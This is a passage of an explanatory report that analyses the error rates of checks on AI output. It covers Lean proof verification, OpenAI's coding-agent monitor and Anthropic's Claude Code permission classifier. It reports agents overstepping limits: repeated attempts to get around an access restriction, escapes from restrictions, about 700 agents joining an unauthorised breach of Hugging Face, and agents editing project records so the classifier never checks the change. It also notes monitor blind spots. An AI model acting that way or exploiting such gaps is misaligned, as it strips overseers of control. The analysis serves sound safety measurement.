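The rates for the two sweeps aren't directly comparable, because the problems differed and models had improved a great deal in ten months. According to Quanta Magazine, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture in May 2026, the first historically significant proof by an AI. Feng and colleagues judged that none of Aletheia's four new results would make a research paper on its own.

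Even at OpenAI's higher success rate, a checker like Aletheia's would have been a poor filter. Suppose the model solved 372 of the 4,000 problems and the verifier recognized every solution. With an f of 22%, the verifier would also have passed about 800 wrong proofs, all of which Lean would have rejected. The verifier's precision would have been 32%.

But OpenAI did not have Lean code for every manuscript. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, or about 156. OpenAI has promised to add more. It warned in its release notes that results without Lean code may contain errors, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

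OpenAI found some of these errors within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others borrowed from it. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October and revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof and in one only to correct an obsolete citation. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, which is a lower bound on the error rate because a day is not long enough to read hundreds of papers. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

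The three withdrawals caused by one wrong sign are also an example of correlated errors. A proof that relies on other unchecked papers inherits their mistakes. Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that none can. OpenAI's 62-page paper on the version for fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of three such papers had an independent 2% chance of a fatal error, the final result would have about a 6% chance of failing. A complete Lean proof avoids this because the kernel also checks every result the proof depends on.

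Nobody has graded the manuscripts that lack Lean code the way Feng and colleagues graded Aletheia's responses, so the precision of the whole release is unknown. If the logic were sound in the 42% of results with Lean certificates and in a share g of the rest, the overall sound share would be 0.42 + 0.58g. That would be 60% if g were 31.5%, Aletheia's rate, and 97% if g were 95%. The 60% figure is probably much too low, because the newer model is much better and OpenAI withdrew few papers.

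### When the formal statement misses the problem

A complete Lean proof establishes the theorem stated in the code, which may differ from the problem in the paper's title. The person or model that translated the problem may have left out a condition or chosen the wrong definition. Lean would then correctly accept a proof of a different statement.

For example, *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture because it follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. This version says that the number of different countable structures satisfying a given set of axioms is either countable or as large as the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that no size lies between those two, so anyone who assumes it can prove this version without learning anything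 about the structures.

Comparing the code with the published problem does not always reveal the mistake. Erdős's problem 75 asks for an infinite graph, a network of points and lines, that requires uncountably many colours if connected points must differ. Its finite parts must also contain large sets of unconnected points. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as stated on Bloom's site, which had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. But Erdős had left out a condition on the size of the graph in that paper, though not in two others. Outside experts noticed the omission. Lean would have accepted the solution, and a reviewer who checked the code against that paper would have found no discrepancy.

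Most of Aletheia's 50 misreadings happened because it was not given the explanations of definitions on Bloom's site, so it often chose a different legitimate meaning of a technical term. Including these explanations in the prompt would have been an easy way to prevent many of the errors.

### Why a wide search finds loopholes

Misstated problems make up a larger share of the solutions than of the problems tried because they are often much easier to solve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements have a loophole, and a model solves 90% of those but only 1% of the sound ones. It will produce 45 proofs that exploit a loophole and about 10 that solve the intended problem. More than 80% of its valid proofs will therefore rely on a loophole, although only 5% of the statements had one. In Aletheia's sweep, misreadings made up 79% of the valid proofs and 7% of the problems tried.

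A stronger model improves the ratio of real solutions to loopholes. If it solved 10% of the sound problems in this example, it would produce 95 real solutions, and loopholes would account for about a third of its valid proofs. That share is highest when the problems are almost too hard for the model, because nearly all the problems it can solve are then misstated ones.

More attempts at the same problems make the model more likely to find each loophole, but they cannot create new ones. If 1% of OpenAI's 4,000 problems had an exploitable misstatement, loopholes could account for at most 40 of its 372 results, or about 11%, however often the model tried. Adding more problems raises that limit, especially if nobody has checked their wording. *Bolzano* (2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts at open questions. Its software also extracts the questions from research papers, so an extraction error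 can create a loophole before the search begins.

Reviewers need to check each statement only once, no matter how many proofs the model attempts or how long they are. noze notes that OpenAI's August release required people to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. One of the most important October results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but its Lean statement is nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Leech and colleagues conclude that this leaves little room for manipulation. They also report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements across the release matched the original problems.

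*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, also tests whether problems are stated correctly by proving easy, known variants of them. If a known result is false under the same definitions, one of the definitions must be wrong. This test would catch many mistakes in translating problems into Lean, but probably not an error Erdős made himself.

### Correct proofs that are not new

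A valid proof of the intended problem may still repeat earlier work. On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched for a published solution and did not find one, so the label has false positives. Aletheia found that five of its 13 solved problems already had published solutions. It solved four others before the team discovered older answers, one of which was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper.

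Lean cannot detect whether a result repeats earlier work. Problem 397 has a simple counterexample, which Aletheia found first and other AI systems later found independently. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces the problem to a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. After OpenAI's August release, two mathematicians said that its results reused earlier arguments without credit, and one of the two said the reused arguments came from his own 2016 paper. mvidmar points out in the newsletter *The AI Architect* that they noticed this by reading the papers.

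More successful proofs require more literature searching, which can take longer than checking the proofs. Feng and colleagues say the longest and hardest part of their project was deciding whether solutions were new and whether they answered the intended problem. At one point they counted nine new results. An earlier version of their paper reported five, the number *From Solvers to Research* still gives, and the version of 5 February 2026 reports four. None of these reductions came from a mistake in a proof.

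## OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents

No program can check whether an AI agent behaved well as conclusively as Lean can check a proof, so companies have a language model read what their agents did and flag anything suspicious. In March 2026, OpenAI published figures for one such monitor, which covers the coding agents its employees use. Those agents can access some of the company's internal systems and could in some cases try to alter its safeguards.

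According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads the whole record of a session after an agent finishes it, including the messages, the agent's commands to other software and their results, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). The monitor looks for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff. OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team review the moderate alerts. Staff see only the sessions the monitor flags, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

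Each candidate is a trajectory, the record of one agent's work on a task. The monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories in five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an AI system deliberately pursues hidden aims.

### What 1,000 alerts imply about false alarms

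If "tens of millions" means at least 10 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert on at most about 1 trajectory in 10,000. Even if every alert was false, the false positive rate f at that level is at most about 1 in 10,000. With 50 million trajectories, the limit would be 1 in 50,000. These figures count each conversation as one trajectory. If conversations contained ten trajectories on average, the limit per conversation would be ten times the limit per trajectory.

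Researchers usually test monitors at much higher false positive rates. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports how much misaligned behaviour several monitors catch at rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. At 1%, a guard model (a language model that screens text for unsafe content) caught 38.8% of it, and the best combination of methods caught 44.8%.

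If f were 1%, the monitor would raise about 100,000 false alarms per 10 million trajectories. Over five months, OpenAI's staff would have to review nearly 700 alerts a day instead of about seven. At ten minutes each, the 100,000 alarms would take one person about ten years to review, while the 1,000 that OpenAI reported would take about a month.

A low alert rate does not show that a monitor is good, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have no false alarms. Stricter thresholds also make a monitor miss more. When the researchers cut the guard model's f from 2% to 0.5%, its true positive rate t fell from 44.1% to 33.7%, or about five percentage points for each halving of f. If t kept falling at that pace, it would be only about 4% at an f of 1 in 10,000. That is a crude extrapolation from a monitor based on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and GPT-5.4 Thinking probably does much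 better. But OpenAI's alert count is compatible with a t of 4% or a much higher one.

The count does not determine the monitor's precision either. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke misbehaviour. If half did, about 500 alerts came from ordinary work, and f was at most 1 in 20,000. Some of the alerts from ordinary work were real. In one case that IT Brief UK describes, an agent repeatedly tried to get around an access restriction before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. The rest of the 500 could be mostly real or mostly false.

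A study of coding agents outside OpenAI suggests that false alarms could make up a large share of the monitor's flags. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which an agent went against what the developer wanted. The model flagged 29,896 episodes, and a second pass by a language model kept only 16,118 of them (54%). The researchers read 100 of the flagged episodes. In some, the model had applied its own standard of good conduct although the developer had not objected. In others, it had attributed a failure to the agent when the cause lay in files missing from the log. OpenAI's monitor looks for more serious conduct and has access to more of the context, so its share of false alarms may be quite different.

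### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers studied the same problem a generation earlier. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. In the earlier example of a small computer installation, a detector needed a false positive rate (f) of about 1 in 100,000 for most of its alarms to be true.

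Axelsson compared this requirement with the detectors of the time. Several had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be true. The best came close, including one from a large test for DARPA, the US military's research agency. That test used simulated network traffic modelled partly on an Air Force base. The detectors caught far fewer unfamiliar attacks than familiar ones but did not raise more false alarms. Axelsson suspected that false alarms stayed level only because the testers had varied the attacks but not the normal traffic.

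OpenAI's evidence on false alarms is free of this weakness because it comes from millions of sessions of real work, but its evidence on missed behaviour still has it because that comes from tests staff designed and incidents they noticed.

Axelsson also described "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". When intrusions are this rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, however bad the detector is. In the example, a switched-off detector would still be correct for 99.998% of log records. Likewise, almost all the trajectories that OpenAI's monitor passed are harmless, but that would be true whether it caught 99% of misbehaviour or 1%.

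### How much misbehaviour the monitor catches

OpenAI said in March that it could not yet measure with confidence how much misbehaviour its monitor missed in real use. It said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that nobody had reported.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, 20 times obviously and 80 times subtly. Employees report the 20 obvious cases, and the monitor flags those and 20 of the subtle ones. The monitor has then flagged every case employees reported, but its t is only 40%. The share of employee reports that it flags is a fair estimate of t only if the cases employees notice are no easier to detect than the ones they miss.

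Planted misbehaviour gives a more direct measurement, because the testers know how many cases there are. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent tries to sabotage code changes, and the latest monitor caught every attempt. OpenAI cautioned that the test is easier for the monitor than real use in several ways. Even if the test were as hard as real use, a monitor with a true catch rate t of 97% would have about a 5% chance of catching all of 100 planted attacks. The larger uncertainty is whether an agent that chose to misbehave would do anything resembling the test.

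A flag also has to reach someone who acts on it. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those flags survive later filters and reach a human reviewer. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks that reach them, the whole process catches 73%. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of planted attacks that reach human review (81% in this example) and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends publishing the delay before detection and the share of each kind of use that companies monitor.

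OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring, mostly from custom or local setups. That could mean up to about 10,000 unmonitored trajectories for every 10 million monitored ones. Missing these could matter more than missing a random 10,000, because agents in unusual setups may also behave unusually or have unusual permissions.

### What zero top-level alerts imply

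The monitor raised no top-level alerts, so its false-alarm rate f at that level is probably below 3 in 10 million. If f were that high and errors were independent, the monitor would have had only a 5% chance of raising no false alarm on 10 million harmless trajectories.

It is much weaker evidence about scheming. Suppose the trajectories contained K cases of behaviour that belonged at the highest level, and the monitor had an independent chance t of catching each one. The chance of no alert is:

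P(no alert) = (1 − t)^K

The table shows this chance for ten cases and the largest number of cases that would still leave at least a 5% chance of no alert.

| True positive rate (t) | Chance of no alert with 10 cases | Largest number of cases | As a share of 10 million trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 0.1% | 4 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 10% | 35% | 28 | 1 in 360,000 |
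| 1% | 90% | 298 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,994 | 1 in 3,300 |

For small t, the largest possible number of undetected cases is about 3/t, so only a higher t reduces it, however many trajectories the monitor reads. Reading 100 million trajectories without an alert, instead of 10 million, would make the highest possible rate of scheming ten times lower but leave the possible number of undetected cases the same.

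The table also assumes that misses are independent, which is optimistic. Suppose all the cases of scheming involve the same kind of behaviour, so the monitor has a 50% chance of recognising every case and a 50% chance of recognising none. Its average t is still 50%, but ten cases would produce no alert half the time, instead of 0.1% of the time. Correlated misses are a realistic worry when a language model monitors agents from the same developer, since models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes.

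The probability that scheming occurred despite the absence of alerts also depends on how likely it was to begin with. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that the trajectories contained ten cases and a 90% chance that they contained none. If t is 50%, the absence of alerts should lower that 10% to about 0.01%. If t is 10%, it should fall to 3.7%, and if t is 1%, only to 9.1%.

Outside evaluators did not consider the starting probability negligible. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, assessed agents inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between mid-February and mid-March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but did not have the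 means to make them very hard to stop. METR did not say that any agent had done this, but the finding is a reason to measure t before treating zero alerts as reassurance.

A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later drew a similar distinction about the company's own tests, stating that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The most useful figure for the monitor would be how often staged scheming triggers a top-level alert, because that rate would show which row of the table applies.

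### Missed behaviour since March

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI noticed them because it was monitoring that use, and it suspended access to the model. It then built a monitor that checks a whole trajectory as it unfolds for sequences of actions that are harmful together even if each one seems acceptable.

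The new monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it, so a false positive now interrupts the user's work instead of adding to a reviewer's queue. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, which the company says has not weakened the protection.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But staff could replay only the incidents they already knew about. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted that the agents had mostly escaped their restrictions to report finished work, which revealed the escapes. An agent with another purpose might not have revealed itself. Like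 the employee reports, the replays therefore measure detection only on cases that were easy enough to find in the first place.

A much larger failure happened where the monitor was not running. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's monitors covered "a significant majority" of internal coding use before the incident but did not run on these tests, so the monitor's t was zero for this behaviour.

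Misbehaviour was also far more common in these tests than in the March figures. According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were between 10,000 and 100,000, then 0.7% to 7% of them joined the attack. At those base rates, even a mediocre monitor with a t of 50% and an f of 1% would have had a precision of 26% to 79%. The same monitor would be almost useless on ordinary coding work if 1 trajectory in 10,000 were bad, because only about 1 alarm in 200 would be true.

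OpenAI later ran its current monitor on records of the incident and concluded that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well the monitor would handle new kinds of behaviour.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a separate security tool had flagged suspicious activity earlier, on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents communicating through an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The tool detected the problem, but the case still counts as a miss if the measure is whether anyone stopped the agents.

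OpenAI has since required responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes it harder to dismiss a true alarm, but it also stops work for every false alarm that staff cannot resolve in time. The low top-level f for ordinary coding suggests that such stoppages would be rare there. They may be more common in cybersecurity tests, where agents are allowed to attack some systems and a monitor has to distinguish authorized attacks from unauthorized ones.

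METR's three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to review, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data.

In September, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra where the model uses tools. If that use produced 100 times the 10 million trajectories considered above, an alert rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 100,000 alerts instead of 1,000. OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

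Astra may misbehave less, or the monitor may catch less of its misbehaviour. The number of true flags depends on both the base rate p and the monitor's t, so halving either would halve it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. However, OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, which supports the explanation that it misbehaves less. Planting the same misbehaviour in records from both models would help separate the two explanations by showing whether t had changed.

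## Claude Code's permission classifier

OpenAI's monitor reads an agent's work after the session ends, but a check can also run before each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and many had probably stopped reading them closely. In March 2026 the company described auto mode, in which a second language model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

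Each candidate is a tool call, which is a single command or other action that the agent attempts. A false positive is a harmless call that the classifier blocks, and a miss is a dangerous call that it allows.

Many tool calls never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits later. The classifier checks almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent could use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the output because it may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier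 may not be able to tell whose job that is.

### A fast filter and a slower check

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no output without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the second stage receives the same input and reasons before deciding. Claude Code blocks the call only if both stages flag it.

Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach that either an employee had refused or a later review had flagged, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

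| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can't block anything the first has allowed, so it can lower the false positive rate f only at the risk of lowering the true positive rate t. It cleared about 95% of the first stage's false positives, but also about 11% of the overreaching actions and 4% of the leaks the first stage had caught.

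The second stage is usually worth having. It raises the ratio t/f from 11 to about 208. If 1 call in 1,000 were dangerous, which is only an assumption, it would raise precision from 1% to 17%. In a million calls, it would release about 81,000 harmless ones and 104 dangerous ones, so it would do more good than harm unless one dangerous call did more harm than about 780 unnecessary blocks.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It comes from 9 misses in 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The increase from 6.6% is only five or six actions. The interval for the synthetic leaks is 4.4% to 7.3%, but nobody knows how closely those leaks resemble real ones. Like the incidents that OpenAI's employees reported, the 52 actions include only overreach that somebody or something had noticed.

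In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorize a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

### From calls to sessions

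With an f of 0.4% per call and independent errors, the earlier formula gives a 33% chance of at least one false block in a session with 100 checked calls. With the first stage alone, nearly every such session would have one.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that the false-alarm rate per call does not determine the rate per session. If each of a session's n calls has a false-alarm rate of f, and the calls are not assumed to be independent, the chance of at least one false alarm can be anywhere from f to n × f, capped at 100%. It is close to f if the false alarms all fall in the same few sessions, and n × f if no session has more than one.

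| Checked calls per session | Sessions with a false block, if errors are independent | Possible range | f needed for 5% of sessions, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7% | 0.4% to 8% | 1 in 390 |
| 100 | 33% | 0.4% to 40% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 500 | 87% | 0.4% to 100% | 1 in 9,750 |

In practice, errors tend to cluster because the calls in a session share a user, a project and a request. If the classifier is wrong about what the user has allowed, it may block several harmless calls for the same reason.

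*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, October 2026) compared the prediction with what happened. Raghav gave an AI agent a secret, such as an access token, and a rule against sharing it. A second agent then spent up to 20 rounds pressing the first to reveal the secret. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) estimated whether the agent was about to leak the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in ordinary sessions where nobody asked for the secret.

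Sessions in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If errors were independent, about 69% of these sessions should have had at least one flag, but only 59% did. Raghav attributes the difference to flags clustering.

The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 51 of these sessions, and chance could produce a gap of ten percentage points. Sessions also varied in length, which lowers the expected share even when errors are independent. But the probe actually flagged 5.5% of calls in these sessions, and at that rate the expected share would be 73% if errors were independent. The result supports clustering but is too imprecise to use as a correction factor for other monitors.

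Figures from the use of auto mode are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. False positives would produce that share if they occurred independently on 0.4% of checked calls and each session had about 26 such calls. Longer sessions with clustered false positives could also produce it, and some of the blocks were presumably correct.

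### Setting a threshold for stopping an agent

The harm from a false positive depends on what the flag triggers. If a flag sends one call to a reviewer, the false positive rate per call determines the reviewer's workload. If a flag stops the agent, the relevant rate is the share of harmless sessions with at least one flag, which was 59% for Raghav's probe.

Engineers can avoid assuming independence by treating each session as one candidate. They take the highest score in each harmless session and set the threshold so that only 5% of these scores exceed it. Clustering needs no separate correction, because multiple flags in the same session count as one.

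Setting the threshold per session made Raghav's probe much less sensitive. The per-call threshold caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%). The per-session threshold, set to stop about one harmless session in 20, caught only 10 of the 38 leaking sessions by the time of the first leak. Raghav therefore suggests using both, the lenient per-call threshold to send calls to review and the strict per-session threshold to stop the agent.

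Setting a strict threshold also requires data from many sessions, however many calls each contains. Suppose engineers use the highest score among m harmless sessions as the threshold. The chance that more than 5% of future harmless sessions would exceed it is at most 0.95^m. This bound first falls below 5% at m = 59, the minimum Gao gives for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. For a 1% limit, the minimum is 299. Because m counts sessions, a thousand calls from ten sessions would meet neither minimum.

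The sessions used to set the threshold must also resemble those in which the monitor will run. When Raghav set the threshold on the sessions used to train the probe, the probe flagged 29% of new harmless sessions instead of about 5%. With other probes, Gao found that thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 19% to 20%.

### Pausing after repeated blocks

When the classifier blocks a call in auto mode, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way, so a false positive usually leads to one retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change these limits. In March, runs with no user present ended when they reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now continues in those runs, though the blocked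 action still does not run.

If errors were independent, false positives would almost never cause a pause. At an f of 0.4%, three false blocks in a row, enough to cause a pause, would occur in about one 100-call session in 160,000. But a block leads to a retry, and the retry may look much like the first attempt. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reports this pattern in tests of auto mode. After the classifier blocked permitted commands to restart services, the agent retried them one at a time, which added to the false positives. If each retry had a 50% chance of another false block, a quarter of first false blocks would end in a pause.

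Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through, much as a model that keeps submitting programs will eventually find one that passes weak tests. If the classifier blocks each dangerous attempt with probability t = 83% and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three such attempts will get at least one through 43% of the time. The rate is probably lower when the attempts are nearly identical, because the classifier will often make the same decision each time.

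Claude Code's classifier does not always give the same verdict on the same request, however. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 actions that went beyond what the user had permitted. The classifier missed 13 of them when the agent first proposed them. When the researchers resubmitted the same requests twice, it missed 10 and then 16.

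### Comparison with human approvers

Whether auto mode makes Claude Code safer depends on how well people would have checked the same calls. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what it presented as a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

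People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. A wider search that sends a human approver more requests therefore lowers the share of dangerous commands they refuse.

Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have helped very little. The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognize.

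The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code may do better. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The comparison does not give the share of harmless requests that the testers or auto mode refused in the same sessions.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

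### Why an independent test found 81% misses

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete files or code branches. The requests were deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers when only some of those jobs were theirs. For each request, a fixed list specified which items the agent was allowed to change. A language model compared the agent's 253 actions with these lists, and a human who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

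| | Forbidden actions blocked | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Overall, auto mode missed 81.0% of forbidden actions and blocked 19.8% of permitted ones. About 55% of the actions it blocked were forbidden, but so were 56% of all the actions, so blocking at random would have done as well. The ratio t/f was just under 1, compared with about 208 in Anthropic's tests.

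Part of the difference comes from file edits. The test environment stored its records of jobs and files inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the record instead, and the classifier never checked the edit. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

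Most of the remaining difference probably comes from which actions were tested. Among 10,000 ordinary calls, most of the harmless ones are easy to recognize. In the stress test, permitted and forbidden actions often used the same command on similarly named items. Both false positive rates can be correct for the same classifier. For example, if 99% of harmless calls are routine with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 1% are borderline with a rate of 32%, the overall rate is 0.42%. About three-quarters of the false blocks then come from borderline calls, so they would cluster in sessions where the user had made a vague request.

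Miss rates also vary with the actions tested. The tests in this table used different versions of auto mode, so the order of the rates matters more than the exact gaps between them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote the attacks in the second row and tested them again after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

| Dangerous or forbidden actions | Missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
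| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the human comparison | 11% |
| Real overreach by employees' agents | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, Yang and colleagues | 54% |
| Ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues, checked actions only | 70% |

Yang and colleagues found a more specific reason for the high rates at the bottom. In November, they ran Ji and colleagues' tasks with OpenAI's Codex, Alibaba's Qwen Code and newer versions of Claude Code. Of the 143 forbidden actions the agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, even though the request never mentioned ownership. No classifier could have reliably inferred such rules from the information available.

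The researchers then added a sentence stating the rule to each request and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. Because the researchers took the added rules from the answer key, these results are close to the best that clearer instructions could achieve. The agents also behaved better when all three repeated the tasks with the rules included, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

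Even without the missing rules, the classifier should have blocked many of these actions under Anthropic's instructions, because the requests were unclear. Anthropic tells it to treat anything the user has not authorized as forbidden, and gives deleting a batch of branches after a vague request to clean them up as an example of an action to block. Applying that standard would also have blocked many permitted actions, since the same requests led to both.

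A stronger model did not solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier model with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus had refused every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions, using a common procedure based on Qwen Code's classifier. Adding the output of the agent's tools helped only when the rules were stated. With the original requests, the overall miss rate stayed at about 60%. With the rules stated, tool output reduced misses from 9% to 2%. The largest improvement was for job cancellations, from 60% to 4%. In those cases, the command often contains only a job number, and the owner's name appears in earlier output. Claude Code's own classifier does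 not receive tool output.

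## Anthropic's vulnerability scans and curl's verdicts

The measured error rates of Claude Code's classifier depended heavily on which actions the answer key treated as forbidden. The measured precision of a vulnerability search also depends on what counts as a genuine finding. In these searches, a language model reads a program's source code and lists possible vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker could use to steal data, crash the program or take over a computer. Many of the items it lists are real mistakes that no attacker could use. In one list of 45 suspected vulnerabilities, precision was 91% if such mistakes counted as genuine findings and 11% if they did not.

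In February 2026, Anthropic began searching open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, for vulnerabilities. It first used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking skills, and later added other Claude models.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

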